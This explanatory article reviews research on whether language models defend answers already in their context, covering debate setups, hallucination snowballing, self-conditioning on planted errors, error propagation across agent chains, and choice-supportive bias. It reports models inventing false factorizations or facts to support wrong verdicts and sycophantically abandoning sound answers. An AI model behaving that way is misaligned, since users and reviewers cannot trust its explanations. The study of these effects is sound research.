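# Do Language Models Defend What They Have Already Said? Visible Answers and Error Correction in Debate and Critique

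## What does it mean for a language model to be committed to an earlier answer?

The commitment effect is the change in a language model's later answers caused by having its own earlier answer in the text it reads. A language model is a program that takes in text and writes more of it. When a user asks the model to check its answer, or a programmer sets several models to discuss the question, the model usually reads its first answer again before writing the next one. This may lead it to defend a mistake it could otherwise have corrected, but it may also keep the model from dropping a right answer as soon as somebody disagrees. The effect matters for any procedure that relies on models revising their work, such as self-review, critique by a second model, or debate.

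The word "commitment" comes from social psychology, where it describes people who feel bound by what they have said. The definition used here requires only that a model answer differently when its earlier answer is visible than when it is not, so the effect can exist even if the model feels nothing.

### The text that the model rereads

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far; the program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, write this down for a model that takes part in a debate:

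$$\hat{x}_l = \arg\max_x P(x \mid \hat{x}_{<l};\ x^{\text{test}};\ \mathcal{M}_r;\ \theta)$$

Here $\hat{x}_l$ is the next word of the reply, $\hat{x}_{<l}$ the words already written, $x^{\text{test}}$ the question with its instructions, $\mathcal{M}_r$ the answers from the previous round of debate, and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. The "arg max" means that the program always takes the most probable word. Many programs instead draw each word at random. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), for instance, draws from the most likely candidates that together cover 90 percent of the probability. With random drawing, the same model can answer the same question differently, so a changed answer does not prove that anything other than chance caused the change.

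Everything to the right of the bar except the parameters is text. This text, called the context, is all that a model reads when it produces its next output, and it includes the model's own earlier outputs. A conversation does not change the parameters, so only the context can contain a trace of an earlier answer.

The model receives a chat as one document, though to a reader it looks like an exchange between two parties who both remember it. Software puts the messages in order and marks each with a role, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model; each message is a turn. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes every request as "independent and stateless". To continue a knock-knock joke, the programmer sends the opening line, the model's "Who's there?" and the next line all together. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers, but the earlier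 turns still go back into the model, and OpenAI bills for them as input each time. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, and OpenAI's example code sends that reasoning back to the model along with the reply, so an experimenter who removed only the answer would hide very little.

The history is only text, so anyone who writes the request can edit it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the corresponding guide for the Claude models, states that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude," so the programmer may write them. An experimenter can therefore delete an answer, leaving the model no memory of it, or insert one the model never gave, labeled as the model's own. This allows researchers to run a clean test that is impossible with human participants, asking the same question with the earlier answer in the context (the shown condition) and without it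 (the hidden condition).

On older Claude models, a programmer could also write the beginning of the current reply, such as "The answer is (", and let the model continue from there. Anthropic calls this a prefill, and its API rejects prefills for models newer than the Claude 4.5 generation. An experimenter can still give these newer models a finished wrong answer in an earlier turn, but can no longer have them continue a partly written one.

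### One round of debate

In multi-agent debate, several model instances, called agents, answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, usually ending in a vote. The version that Tian and colleagues treat as standard comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024). In one of its examples, two agents count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. They first work alone. Agent 1 sets up the wrong equation, tries a few numbers and answers 225, while Agent 2 correctly answers 595 (175 + 140 + 280). Each agent then receives the other's solution and a request for an updated response. Agent 1 now accepts that there are 140 rubies, but it repeats a version of its earlier misreading when counting the emeralds and answers 560. One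 round later, it answers 595.

The program that Du and colleagues published keeps a separate list of messages for each agent. It adds the question as a user message, then the agent's answer as an assistant message. For the next round, it adds the other agents' answers in a new user message, which opens with "These are the solutions to the problem from other agents" and repeats the question. Then it sends the whole list. So when Agent 1 writes its second answer, its input includes the question, its own answer of 225 under the assistant label, and the answer 595 under the user label. The program deletes nothing between rounds, so by the third round the list holds two of the agent's own earlier answers.

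We can't tell from the transcript, meaning the record of statements so far, whether Agent 1 arrived at 560 because it was committed to its first attempt and accepted only one correction to it. In its second answer, Agent 1 refers to the 225 as something that "one agent" found, although the role label marked it as Agent 1's own. The old assumption may have survived because it was there to read, or the model might have misread the clause about emeralds on a fresh attempt too. A second run with the 225 removed from the context would help distinguish between these explanations.

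Debate programs differ in where they put the agent's last answer. Choi and colleagues make it an optional input. Their standard prompt quotes it in the user message after the words "This was your most recent opinion" and lists the peers' opinions below it. Their anonymized prompt places the same text among the other opinions in random order, with nothing to mark whose it is. The agent still reads all of its earlier answer, so anonymizing the answer is a different intervention from hiding it.

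An answer in this loop is public in two senses, because the agent that gave it will read it again and other agents will read it too. The two can occur separately. A model may reread private notes that nobody else sees, or the program may show an agent's answer to its peers but leave it out of the agent's own prompt. Most experiments vary only whether the model sees its own earlier answer, by keeping it in the context or removing it, and include no audience. Whether an audience has any further effect is a separate question, and a model can detect an audience only through its context, from an instruction that mentions other readers or from their replies.

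### What the effect is not

Suppose a model gives the same answer twice. The dullest explanation is that it had good grounds for the answer, or bad grounds that have not gone away, and would have given it again in any case. Choi and colleagues offer a scheme that makes the distinction exact. They describe an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer, and the chance of giving an answer is its share of the total. When the agent reads answers before the next round, each one adds to the weight of the option it names. The agent's own last answer adds an amount $w_i$ and the peer's answer adds $w_j$. If the two disagree, then

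$$P(\text{keep own}) = \frac{\alpha_{\text{own}} + w_i}{T}, \qquad P(\text{adopt peer's}) = \frac{\alpha_{\text{peer}} + w_j}{T}$$

where the $\alpha$'s are the weights before reading and $T$ is the sum of all weights afterwards. They call these two chances obstinacy and conformity.

In a hypothetical example, the agent starts with a weight of 6 on its own answer, 3 on the peer's and 1 on everything else.

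- With the agent's own answer hidden ($w_i = 0$, a small extension of the scheme) and $w_j = 1$, it repeats itself with probability 6/11, or 55 percent. This is unchanged belief and involves no commitment.
- With its own answer in view and counting exactly as much as the peer's ($w_i = w_j = 1$), the figure is 7/12, or 58 percent.
- If the agent gives extra weight to an answer because it is the agent's own ($w_i = 3$), the figure is 9/14, or 64 percent.

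The commitment effect is the rise above 55 percent. The agent stood by its answer 64 percent of the time, so the effect is 9 percentage points. An observer who saw only the 64 percent figure would greatly overestimate the effect.

The step from 55 to 58 percent in this example has nothing to do with authorship. Psychologists call it anchoring when a number someone has seen influences their later estimate, even if the number is irrelevant. Any text in a model's context may have a similar effect. A comparison of shown and hidden conditions therefore combines this general effect with any effect specific to the model's own words. To separate the two, an experimenter needs another condition that attributes the same text to someone else. If the model is equally likely to keep the answer in that condition, anchoring is the better description.

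Sycophancy is the opposite tendency, in which the model gives way to another party's stated view more than that party's evidence warrants. In a medical example from Choi and colleagues, an infant has persistent diarrhoea after a bout of enteritis, and the agent has chosen option B, transient lactase deficiency. A peer blames the lactose in the cow's milk formula, which is an argument for B, but answers A, fructose intolerance. The agent repeats its reasoning, again calls B "the correct choice", notes the peer's opinion and answers A. It has abandoned its own visible answer despite having a sound argument for it. Agents in debates do this often, as a later section describes, so a commitment effect can exist and still be outweighed by sycophancy. The two effects can also mask each other in a simple count of changed answers.

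### Commitment in people

The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard published the classic human experiment on this question in 1955, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They used a task from Solomon Asch, in which a participant says which of three lines matches a given line in length. The task is easy, but the other people in the session announce the same wrong line on 12 of 18 trials. Each participant went through two such series, one with the lines in view and one from memory a few seconds after seeing them, and so had 24 chances to follow the majority into an error.

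In the anonymous version of the experiment, participants sat separated by partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and saw the supposed answers of three others as lights on a panel. They differed in whether and how they recorded a judgment before seeing the lights. Some kept it in their heads. Others wrote it on a Magic Pad, a toy slate that wipes clean when the user lifts the plastic cover, and erased it after each trial, knowing that nobody else would see it. The rest wrote on paper, either on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away or on a sheet that they signed and handed to the experimenter. Deutsch and Gerard counted the errors that matched the majority's.

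| First judgment | Mean errors, anonymous | Mean errors, face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in the head | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Written on the erasable pad | 3.90 | not run |
| Written on an unsigned sheet | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Written on a signed sheet | 1.38 | 2.52 |

The pad cut the errors by about a third, and paper cut them by more than three quarters. The pad is the nearest human counterpart to an answer that only the model rereads, because the writing was still there when the participant pressed the button. The signed sheet added an audience, though it was the experimenter and not the majority. The unsigned sheet worked as well as the signed one, even though nobody was going to collect it. Deutsch and Gerard had a "hunch" that participants treated anything they could not erase as something others might see. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and each anonymous condition had only 11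 to 13 people.

The comparison with models is loose, especially when it comes to memory. Participants who wrote nothing down still remembered what they had thought, and Deutsch and Gerard suggest that the pad helped partly by keeping people from misremembering it. A model in the hidden condition has no memory of its earlier answer, so it cannot misremember it.

In this experiment, commitment protected correct judgments. Asch's control participants, who judged the lines alone, made less than one error each on average, so nearly everything that Deutsch and Gerard's participants wrote down was right and the majority was wrong. Commitment would presumably also have preserved wrong first answers against a well-informed majority, but the design could not test this because there were hardly any wrong first answers to correct.

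Commitment to an earlier answer may be protective in debate too. The 2023 version of the debate paper by Du and colleagues reports that the agents were relatively "agreeable", and that prompts which made them more "stubborn" led to longer debates and better final answers. The prompts differed only slightly in wording. The one for longer debates presented the other agents' opinions as "additional advice", while the one for shorter debates asked for a response "based off" them.

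### Counting gains and losses

If holding on can be right or wrong, the number of corrected errors is a poor measure of a remedy. Two rates are necessary. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after debate, review or a second attempt. The subversion rate, *s*, is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. With initial accuracy *p*, the change in accuracy is

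$$(1-p)\,c - p\,s$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with *p* = 0.7, so that 70 first answers are right and 30 are wrong. With *c* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.1, the second attempt corrects 12 answers and spoils 7, a gain of 5 points. If a remedy makes the model more likely to revise, raising the rates to *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, the second attempt corrects 15 answers and spoils 14, a gain of 1 point. The remedy increases the number of corrections but lowers final accuracy from 75% to 71%.

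Revision raises accuracy only if the ratio of the correction rate to the subversion rate, *c*/*s*, is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's initial accuracy. This threshold rises with initial accuracy, from about 2.3 at 70 percent to 9 at 90 percent. Making a model more willing to change its answers may therefore help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones, even if *c* and *s* are the same for both.

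Published results often give only the accuracy before and after a model reviews its answers, which doesn't show how many errors it corrected or how many right answers it changed to wrong ones. When Du and colleagues had a single ChatGPT model from 2023 reflect on its own answers, its accuracy rose from 67.0 to 72.1 percent on arithmetic and fell from 63.9 to 57.7 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. The drop on MMLU could mean that the model corrected nothing and changed about 10 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, or that it corrected a quarter of its errors and changed about 24 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. Both changes in accuracy are also only slightly larger than the margins of error, which are close to 5 points on each figure, so chance may account for much of either. The wording of the request can also affect the result. For an agent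 without peers, the published program for grade school mathematics asks the model to double check its answer and then to "reiterate" it, which suggests repeating the answer rather than correcting it.

The choice of *p* needs some care for debates, because a vote among several agents usually beats one agent before any discussion. On grade school mathematics, Du and colleagues report 77.0 percent for a single agent, 81.0 percent for a majority vote without debate, and 85.0 percent for debate. Debate therefore gains 8 points over the single agent but 4 over the vote, and only those 4 can come from agents reading one another's answers.

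## Do models add new errors to support a wrong answer they have already given?

A wrong answer does more harm if the model then makes false claims to support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) call this pattern snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a model. They count a false supporting claim as part of a snowball only if the same model rejects the claim when asked about it separately. The first version of the paper, from May 2023, covered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the 2024 version added Meta's open model LLaMA2-70B-chat.

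### Questions that invite a verdict first

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- Is this number prime? Every number is a prime between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer is always yes.
- Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? The researchers removed every pair for which such a senator exists, so the right answer is always no.
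- Can a traveler get from one city to another, given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities? The right answer is again always no.

Because each set has only one right answer, a model that answers wrongly and then explains its answer has to make a particular kind of false claim that is easy to check, such as a factorization of a prime or a flight that is not on the list.

Like people, the models usually said yes or no first and explained afterwards. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" in 95.67 percent of its replies, and GPT-3.5 in 98.40 percent. A model does only a limited amount of computation before each token. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that this is too little to test large numbers for primality or trace routes through large networks, if some standard conjectures in complexity theory hold. The proof applies only to problems above a certain size, which these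 questions may not reach, and it does not cover the questions about senators. The models did badly on all three sets of questions. On average, GPT-3.5 answered 60 percent wrongly, LLaMA2-70B-chat 67 percent and GPT-4 83 percent.

### From the first word to the invented factors

One of the primes is 9791. GPT-4 begins its reply with "No", which stays in the context, and goes on to say that 9791 is not a prime number. It then writes that the number "can be factored into", a sentence that no pair of factors can make true. It gives 13 × 751, which is actually 9763. GPT-4 could have avoided a false factorization only by breaking off and withdrawing the "No". Zhang and colleagues saw it correct itself like this in only a few cases.

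They then tested whether the model could recognize the factors as false. GPT-3.5 extracted the factors from each reply, and the researchers checked 30 of these extractions by hand. In a new session without the original answer in context, they asked GPT-4 whether 9791 is divisible by 13 and whether it is divisible by 751, and it answered no to both. For the senators, GPT-3.5 extracted the name, and the researchers asked whether that person had represented the state and attended the college. For the flights, they found the faulty leg of the route by hand and asked about it with the flight list in the context.

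The table gives the number of wrong answers whose supporting claim the model rejected in the new session, out of all its wrong answers.

| Model | Prime numbers | Senators | Flights | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, spring 2023 | 125 of 339 | 98 of 153 | 396 of 410 | 67% |
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 346 of 374 | 323 of 435 | 417 of 442 | 87% |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 215 of 248 | 257 of 265 | 474 of 487 | 94% |
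| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 470 of 473 | 363 of 471 | 464 of 485 | 91% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 478 of 494 | 237 of 263 | 356 of 381 | 93% |

The paper reports GPT-3.5's 98 of 153 as 68.6 percent, but it is 64.1 percent, so either the count or the percentage is wrong. The error changes the average by less than two points. The averages also combine very different results. In 2023, GPT-3.5 rejected nearly all of its invented flights but little more than a third of its invented factors.

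### Changing the prompt or the sampling

If models make these errors because they answer too early, asking them to reason first should help. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83 to 4 percent and GPT-3.5's fell from 60 to 9 percent. With this prompt, neither model got any senator questions wrong. The results for LLaMA2-70B-chat were mixed.

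GPT-4 still gave 58 wrong answers under the new prompt, and 55 of them snowballed, meaning that GPT-4 supported the error with a claim that it rejected in a new session. There had been 1,086 such cases under the original prompt, so the new prompt removed most snowballs by preventing the first mistake, but it did much less once a mistake had occurred. In one reply, GPT-3.5 wrote that a traveler in city E had three onward flights when there were only two, and then sent the traveler on the flight that did not exist. A model can therefore commit itself to an error in the middle of its reasoning, before it has given any answer.

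The prompt also worked less well when one question contained three problems, such as three numbers to test or three states to search for senators. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions, and Zhang and colleagues found snowballing in over 65 percent of those. The models again gave a verdict early, despite the instruction to go step by step.

Changing how the program picks tokens made little difference. A higher temperature makes it pick less probable tokens more often, but raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9 moved GPT-4's error rate only from 83.4 to 81.7 percent, and the share of rejected claims only from 87.0 to 84.9 percent. Beam search keeps several partial replies and finally chooses the most probable, so a reply that starts with the right word can be chosen even if the wrong word was more probable at first. Zhang and colleagues could try beam search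 only on LLaMA2-70B-chat, because OpenAI did not offer it. With ten partial replies, errors on the primes fell from 49.6 to 35.2 percent, but errors on the senators rose from 53.0 to 73.0 percent, and the average stayed at 66.7 percent.

### Did the model know?

Zhang and colleagues conclude on a conference slide that the high recognition rates show the models have "the necessary knowledge" to see that their claims are wrong. That is fair if knowledge means the ability to answer a question correctly when asked, but the model may not have been using that ability when it wrote the false claim. When GPT-4 wrote "13 × 751", nobody had asked it to divide 9791 by 13. In the new session it only has to do that division, which is much easier than establishing that 9791 is prime.

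The prime numbers are also weak evidence because "No" is both the wrong answer to the original question and the right answer to the question about the factor. A model that said "No" to everything would get every prime wrong and then reject every factor, so it would appear to snowball constantly even if it knew nothing about division. GPT-3.5's results moved in this direction between the two test dates, with wrong answers rising from 339 to 473 and the share of rejected factors from 37 to 99 percent. The other two sets do not have this flaw, because a wrong answer there means "Yes". But the published rates cover only false claims. A model that tends to doubt any specific claim it is asked about would reject the false claims in all three sets, and only its answers about true claims would reveal that tendency.

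One senator example supports the researchers' reading better than the rates do. GPT-4 said that New Hampshire had had a senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. It wrote that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College in 1827 "and later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School". In the new session it gave his alma mater as Bowdoin and denied that it was Pennsylvania. The original reply already included the right college, and the model had added a second one that would make its "Yes" correct. GPT-4 also named Willis Smith as a North Carolina senator who had graduated from Dartmouth, which he never attended. It repeated the claim in the new session. Here the model had its facts wrong, and Zhang and colleagues do not count the error as snowballing.

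A better test would ask about the factor both in a new session, where the model can't see its wrong answer, and straight after that answer. Zhang and colleagues report only the new session. They also don't report what happens when someone else supplies the wrong verdict and the model has to explain it. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains snowballing without assuming that the model defends its earlier answer. It proposes that words in the context strengthen learned associations with other words, much as a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely. The words "not a prime number" would then make a factorization more likely, whoever had written them.

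Researchers can also try to measure how a model assesses an answer while writing it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) uses probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to distinguish true statements from false ones. On the model's own answers, the probes seemed to detect what the model internally treated as true at that moment, which could differ from the facts. This signal also predicted whether the model would retract the answer. A correct reply in a later session can't replace this measurement, because it doesn't show how the model assessed the original answer while writing it.

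The limited evidence on uncertainty suggests that it gives at most a brief warning of an error. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the next-token probabilities of several open models, as they wrote long factual answers, with those of a stronger model. At the first false claim, the weaker model's uncertainty jumped as its probabilities spread over more possible tokens. This uncertainty fell back by half within one token, while the disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. By the time the weaker model began to support its claim, its probabilities showed little sign of doubt. The initial jump is also hard to interpret. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) finds that in short answers, where the first token determines the answer, a wide spread can mean that the probability is split between different answers or only between different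 wordings of the same one.

### A record full of mistakes

False claims also tend to follow one another when the model has no single verdict to defend. In Chakrabarti's tests of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. The ratio grew with model size, although larger models were more accurate. After a true claim, the chance of a false one fell from 74 percent in the smallest model to 29 percent in the largest. Multiplying these figures by the ratios gives chances of about 80 and 50 percent after a false claim. These are correlations, though, and two neighboring claims may both be false because the model knows little about that part of the subject.

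Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, avoided this problem by inserting the errors themselves. They gave the model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and asked it to keep a running total as they named words from the list. In their example, "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31) bring the total to 57, and "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) then bring it to −39. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake isn't counted again on every later turn.

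The models became less accurate as the conversation went on. This could have been because the context was growing longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat because of length alone, even when every past reply was correct. It fell further as the share of wrong replies rose, and they call this further drop self-conditioning.

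Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones, but not the errors in them. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they too became less accurate when it did. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this decline has the same source as models' ability to give better answers after seeing good examples in a prompt. Models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, so a record of bad arithmetic leads to more bad arithmetic.

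Self-conditioning therefore differs from snowballing. An addition error at turn 100 does not support a wrong total at turn 40, so the model is continuing a pattern and has no answer to justify. The planted errors always appeared as the model's own replies, so the experiment cannot show whether the same errors would do as much harm if they were attributed to someone else.

When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, however, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that these models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards reaching the goal and may weaken their tendency to continue text in the most likely way. The second is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models started afresh each time, and their new reasoning did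 not mention the earlier answers. The result comes from one family of models and one simple task.

Gemma3, an ordinary open model from Google, still made more errors after a faulty history when it was told to reason by writing out its steps. The researchers consider this test hard to interpret because they had to generate the earlier reasoning, including its mistakes, with a program. They also asked models to recheck the total on every turn. This helped Gemma3 at first, but its accuracy collapsed once the rechecking filled its context. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Removing older turns from the history did help, as a later section examines.

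The evidence is less rigorous outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated agent failures on three more realistic tests and judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). Typically, the agent repeated a step that had already failed. This may be self-conditioning, but an agent that couldn't find an alternative would do the same.

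The 2023 figures on snowballing are probably too pessimistic for current models. Even the March 2024 rerun predates models trained to reason at length before they reply, which no longer have to settle a hard question with their first word. But the Qwen3 result concerns sums, not invented justifications, and GPT-3.5's imaginary flight shows that a false step within the reasoning can also lead to further errors.

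### Errors inherited from another agent

When agents work in a chain, later agents can add support for a false figure that an earlier one produced. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. All four run on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each later agent receives only the text from the agent before it, so the reviewer never sees the filings.

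Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures in the researcher's output, moving dollar amounts by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In their illustrative example, an error raises Boeing's cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst then reports an increase of 8.3 percent, the writer attributes this to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer praises the reasoning.

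They then checked the output of each stage in two ways. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model outside the chain, looked for suspicious claims without access to the correct figures. A simple program compared the numbers in the text with those figures.

| Output of | Errors GPT-4o detected | Errors the program detected |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
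| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

By the final report, 82 of the 346 errors escaped both checks. Singh and Pawar think detection declined because each rewrite hides the error more deeply. Part of the decline may be harmless, because an agent that drops a false figure leaves nothing to detect. In a second version of the chain, run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without any checks, about 39 percent of the planted errors did not appear in the final report.

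The same caution applies to their finding that late checks are almost useless. When they placed a checking program after each of the first three agents, it caught 75.4 percent of the errors at the first handover and only 10.7 percent at the third. But both percentages are shares of all 346 errors, and only 24.6 percent of those were still in the text by the third handover. The last check therefore caught roughly four in ten of the errors that remained. Checking at every handover left far fewer errors in the final report than a single check at the end (16.2 against 58.4 percent). Some of that advantage is unrelated to timing, since no agent was left to correct the errors that the program reported at the end.

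The analyst and the writer never gave the original figure, and GPT-4o had given no earlier answer when it judged the text, so none of them was defending its own answer. In the Boeing illustration, the writer still explains a cost increase that rests on a false number, much as GPT-4 explained why a prime number was not prime. A model that treats a conclusion as given may invent support for it regardless of who reached it, and this could explain some of the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues observed.

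## How much does seeing its own answer stop a model from changing it?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, compared the shown and hidden conditions on questions about the latitudes of cities. Models changed their answers much less often when they could see them. The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias, meaning that having chosen an option makes a model more confident in it and less ready to leave it. They also found an opposite bias, in which models overreact to contradiction. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint. The abstract of the later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, describes the same two biases.

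### The two-turn test

Most of the results concern Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. In the first turn, the model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was 50 percent above or below the true latitude, which made the task hard enough that the model got about three questions in four right. In the second turn, it read the exchange again together with some advice and gave a final answer. The researchers varied three things:

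- The model's first reply appeared either as written or as "My answer is xx", with a note explaining the replacement.
- A second model agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or gave no answer.
- The prompt put the second model's accuracy at 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 percent.

This makes 36 combinations, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each. The second model did not exist, so Kumaran and colleagues supplied whatever answer the condition required. They count a change of mind whenever the final answer differs from the first. The term is a little loose for the hidden condition, where Gemma answers again without seeing its first answer.

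The researchers measured the model's initial confidence from the probabilities of the tokens "a" and "b", which they rescaled to match its accuracy on 40,000 other questions. Because they didn't ask the model how confident it was, no trace of its initial confidence appeared in the context.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives another reason to prefer token probabilities to stated confidence. Kumaran asked models to rate their confidence in an answer, then showed them the answer and let them either stand by it or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning first, including the newer Gemma 4, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities predicted correctness better than the ratings did. A study that relied on stated confidence might therefore partly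 measure the model's readiness to stand by its answer, which is what the study was trying to explain.

### Changes with and without the answer in view

Across all three kinds of advice, Gemma changed an average of 32.5 percent of its answers when it couldn't see them and 13.1 percent when it could. When the second model contradicted it, Gemma changed 85.0 percent of hidden answers and 39.2 percent of visible ones. When the second model agreed or gave no answer, Gemma changed none of its visible answers.

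The averages also imply that Gemma changed about 12 percent of its hidden answers when it received no advice. This ordinary variation comes from random sampling and small differences between the prompts. Without advice, Gemma changed none of its visible answers. The commitment effect was therefore about 12 percentage points without advice and 46 points under contradiction. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in its first choice by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the prompt contained nothing new about the city.

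The table shows how often four models changed their answers when the second model contradicted them.

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o is the exception. Without advice, it strongly tended to repeat answers it could see, changing only 0.7 percent of them, compared with 35.2 percent of hidden answers. But after one contradiction, it changed visible answers almost as often as hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the small gap to a ceiling, because GPT-4o changed hidden answers so often that the rate could hardly go higher. A ceiling doesn't explain why the visible rate was also high, since that rate had plenty of room to be lower.

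The result for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, comes from only 150 questions per condition. A fifth model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, changed its answer more often after agreement than after contradiction, so its results provide little evidence about commitment.

The bias also appears outside questions about latitude. Gemma 3 12B held on to visible answers on factual questions with four options too. The researchers described its behavior on these questions with a statistical model that used its initial confidence, the advice and whether its answer was visible. The same statistical model then predicted Gemma's choices on multiple-choice arithmetic problems fairly well.

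### Copying, context or authorship?

A model that copied its last answer without looking at the question would also change its answer less often in the shown condition. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, a question it always gets right, and replaced its answer with the wrong number. Gemma changed 74.5 percent of the planted answers, compared with 8.8 percent of its own correct ones. This rules out blind copying, but the test is easy to pass because the model's knowledge can outweigh almost anything in the context. On latitudes, the model is often unsure, so the visible text may count for more. Gemma also kept the odd number about a quarter of the time, but that average covers all types of advice, so we can't tell how much the planted answer contributed by itself.

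Models may also rely more on what they read than on what they have to recall. In the main test, the model had to recall the latitudes from its parameters, while its answer was in the prompt. To put both in the prompt, the researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed all their latitudes there. Gemma still changed 33.2 percent of hidden answers and only 17.2 percent of visible ones. According to the paper's main text, this gap is not significantly smaller than the original one, but according to a figure caption, it is. Either way, most of the effect remained. Finding one city in a list of 400 is still harder than reading a single-letter answer, so convenience may play some part.

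The last control tested authorship by telling Gemma that the visible answer came from another model "of similar size". Gemma then changed 33.2 percent of visible answers and 31.3 percent of hidden ones, so seeing the answer made no significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on the answer being the model's own, and is not anchoring to any visible answer.

This is the strongest evidence for a true commitment effect, but the prompt that attributed the answer to another model also described that model's accuracy as unknown. Gemma's own answers never came with this warning. The same prompt gave the adviser's exact accuracy rate, and any reader might ignore a source of unknown accuracy in favor of one with a stated record. A fairer control would attach the warning to Gemma's own answer too, or leave it out of both prompts.

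### "Chosen by you"

A different kind of experiment also suggests that authorship matters. In psychology, choice-supportive bias originally referred to people's tendency to remember the options they chose as better than they were. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted this research for language models in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*.

In their memory test, a model read about the good and bad features of five pairs of options and chose one option from each pair. Later in the same conversation, it had to say which option each feature belonged to. Most of the 17 models were more accurate about the good features of options they had chosen. The GPT models were also more accurate about the bad features of those options, which looks more like a tendency to link everything to the chosen option than a defense of the choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias,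 and larger models generally showed less bias than smaller ones in the same family.

In the other test, which did not depend on recall, one agent picked between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits. Another agent then read the descriptions and the decision, and interpreted each candidate's neutral traits. GPT-4o rated these interpretations from −5 for unfavorable to 5 for favorable. All 19 models interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits unfavorably, while most were favorable or roughly neutral about the chosen candidate's. The pattern was similar for 284 university-educated people, whose average ratings were 2.11 for the chosen candidate and −2.17 for the rejected one.

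Zhuang and colleagues then changed "was chosen" in the prompt to "was chosen by you", and the gap between the two ratings grew from 3.9 to 5.8 points. The second agent had not chosen anyone, so the added words were only a label. This is consistent with the authorship control in the latitude experiment, where a sentence about who had written the answer removed the effect. However, the reported significance tests compare the chosen and rejected candidates under each wording, and do not test whether the gap grew.

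The basic gap is harder to interpret because it could come from the choice itself or from the candidates' other traits. The first agent presumably chose the candidate whose traits looked better, and someone with good reasons to favor a candidate may also interpret the neutral traits favorably. The experiment cannot separate these two influences because it has no condition that hides the decision or reports the opposite one.

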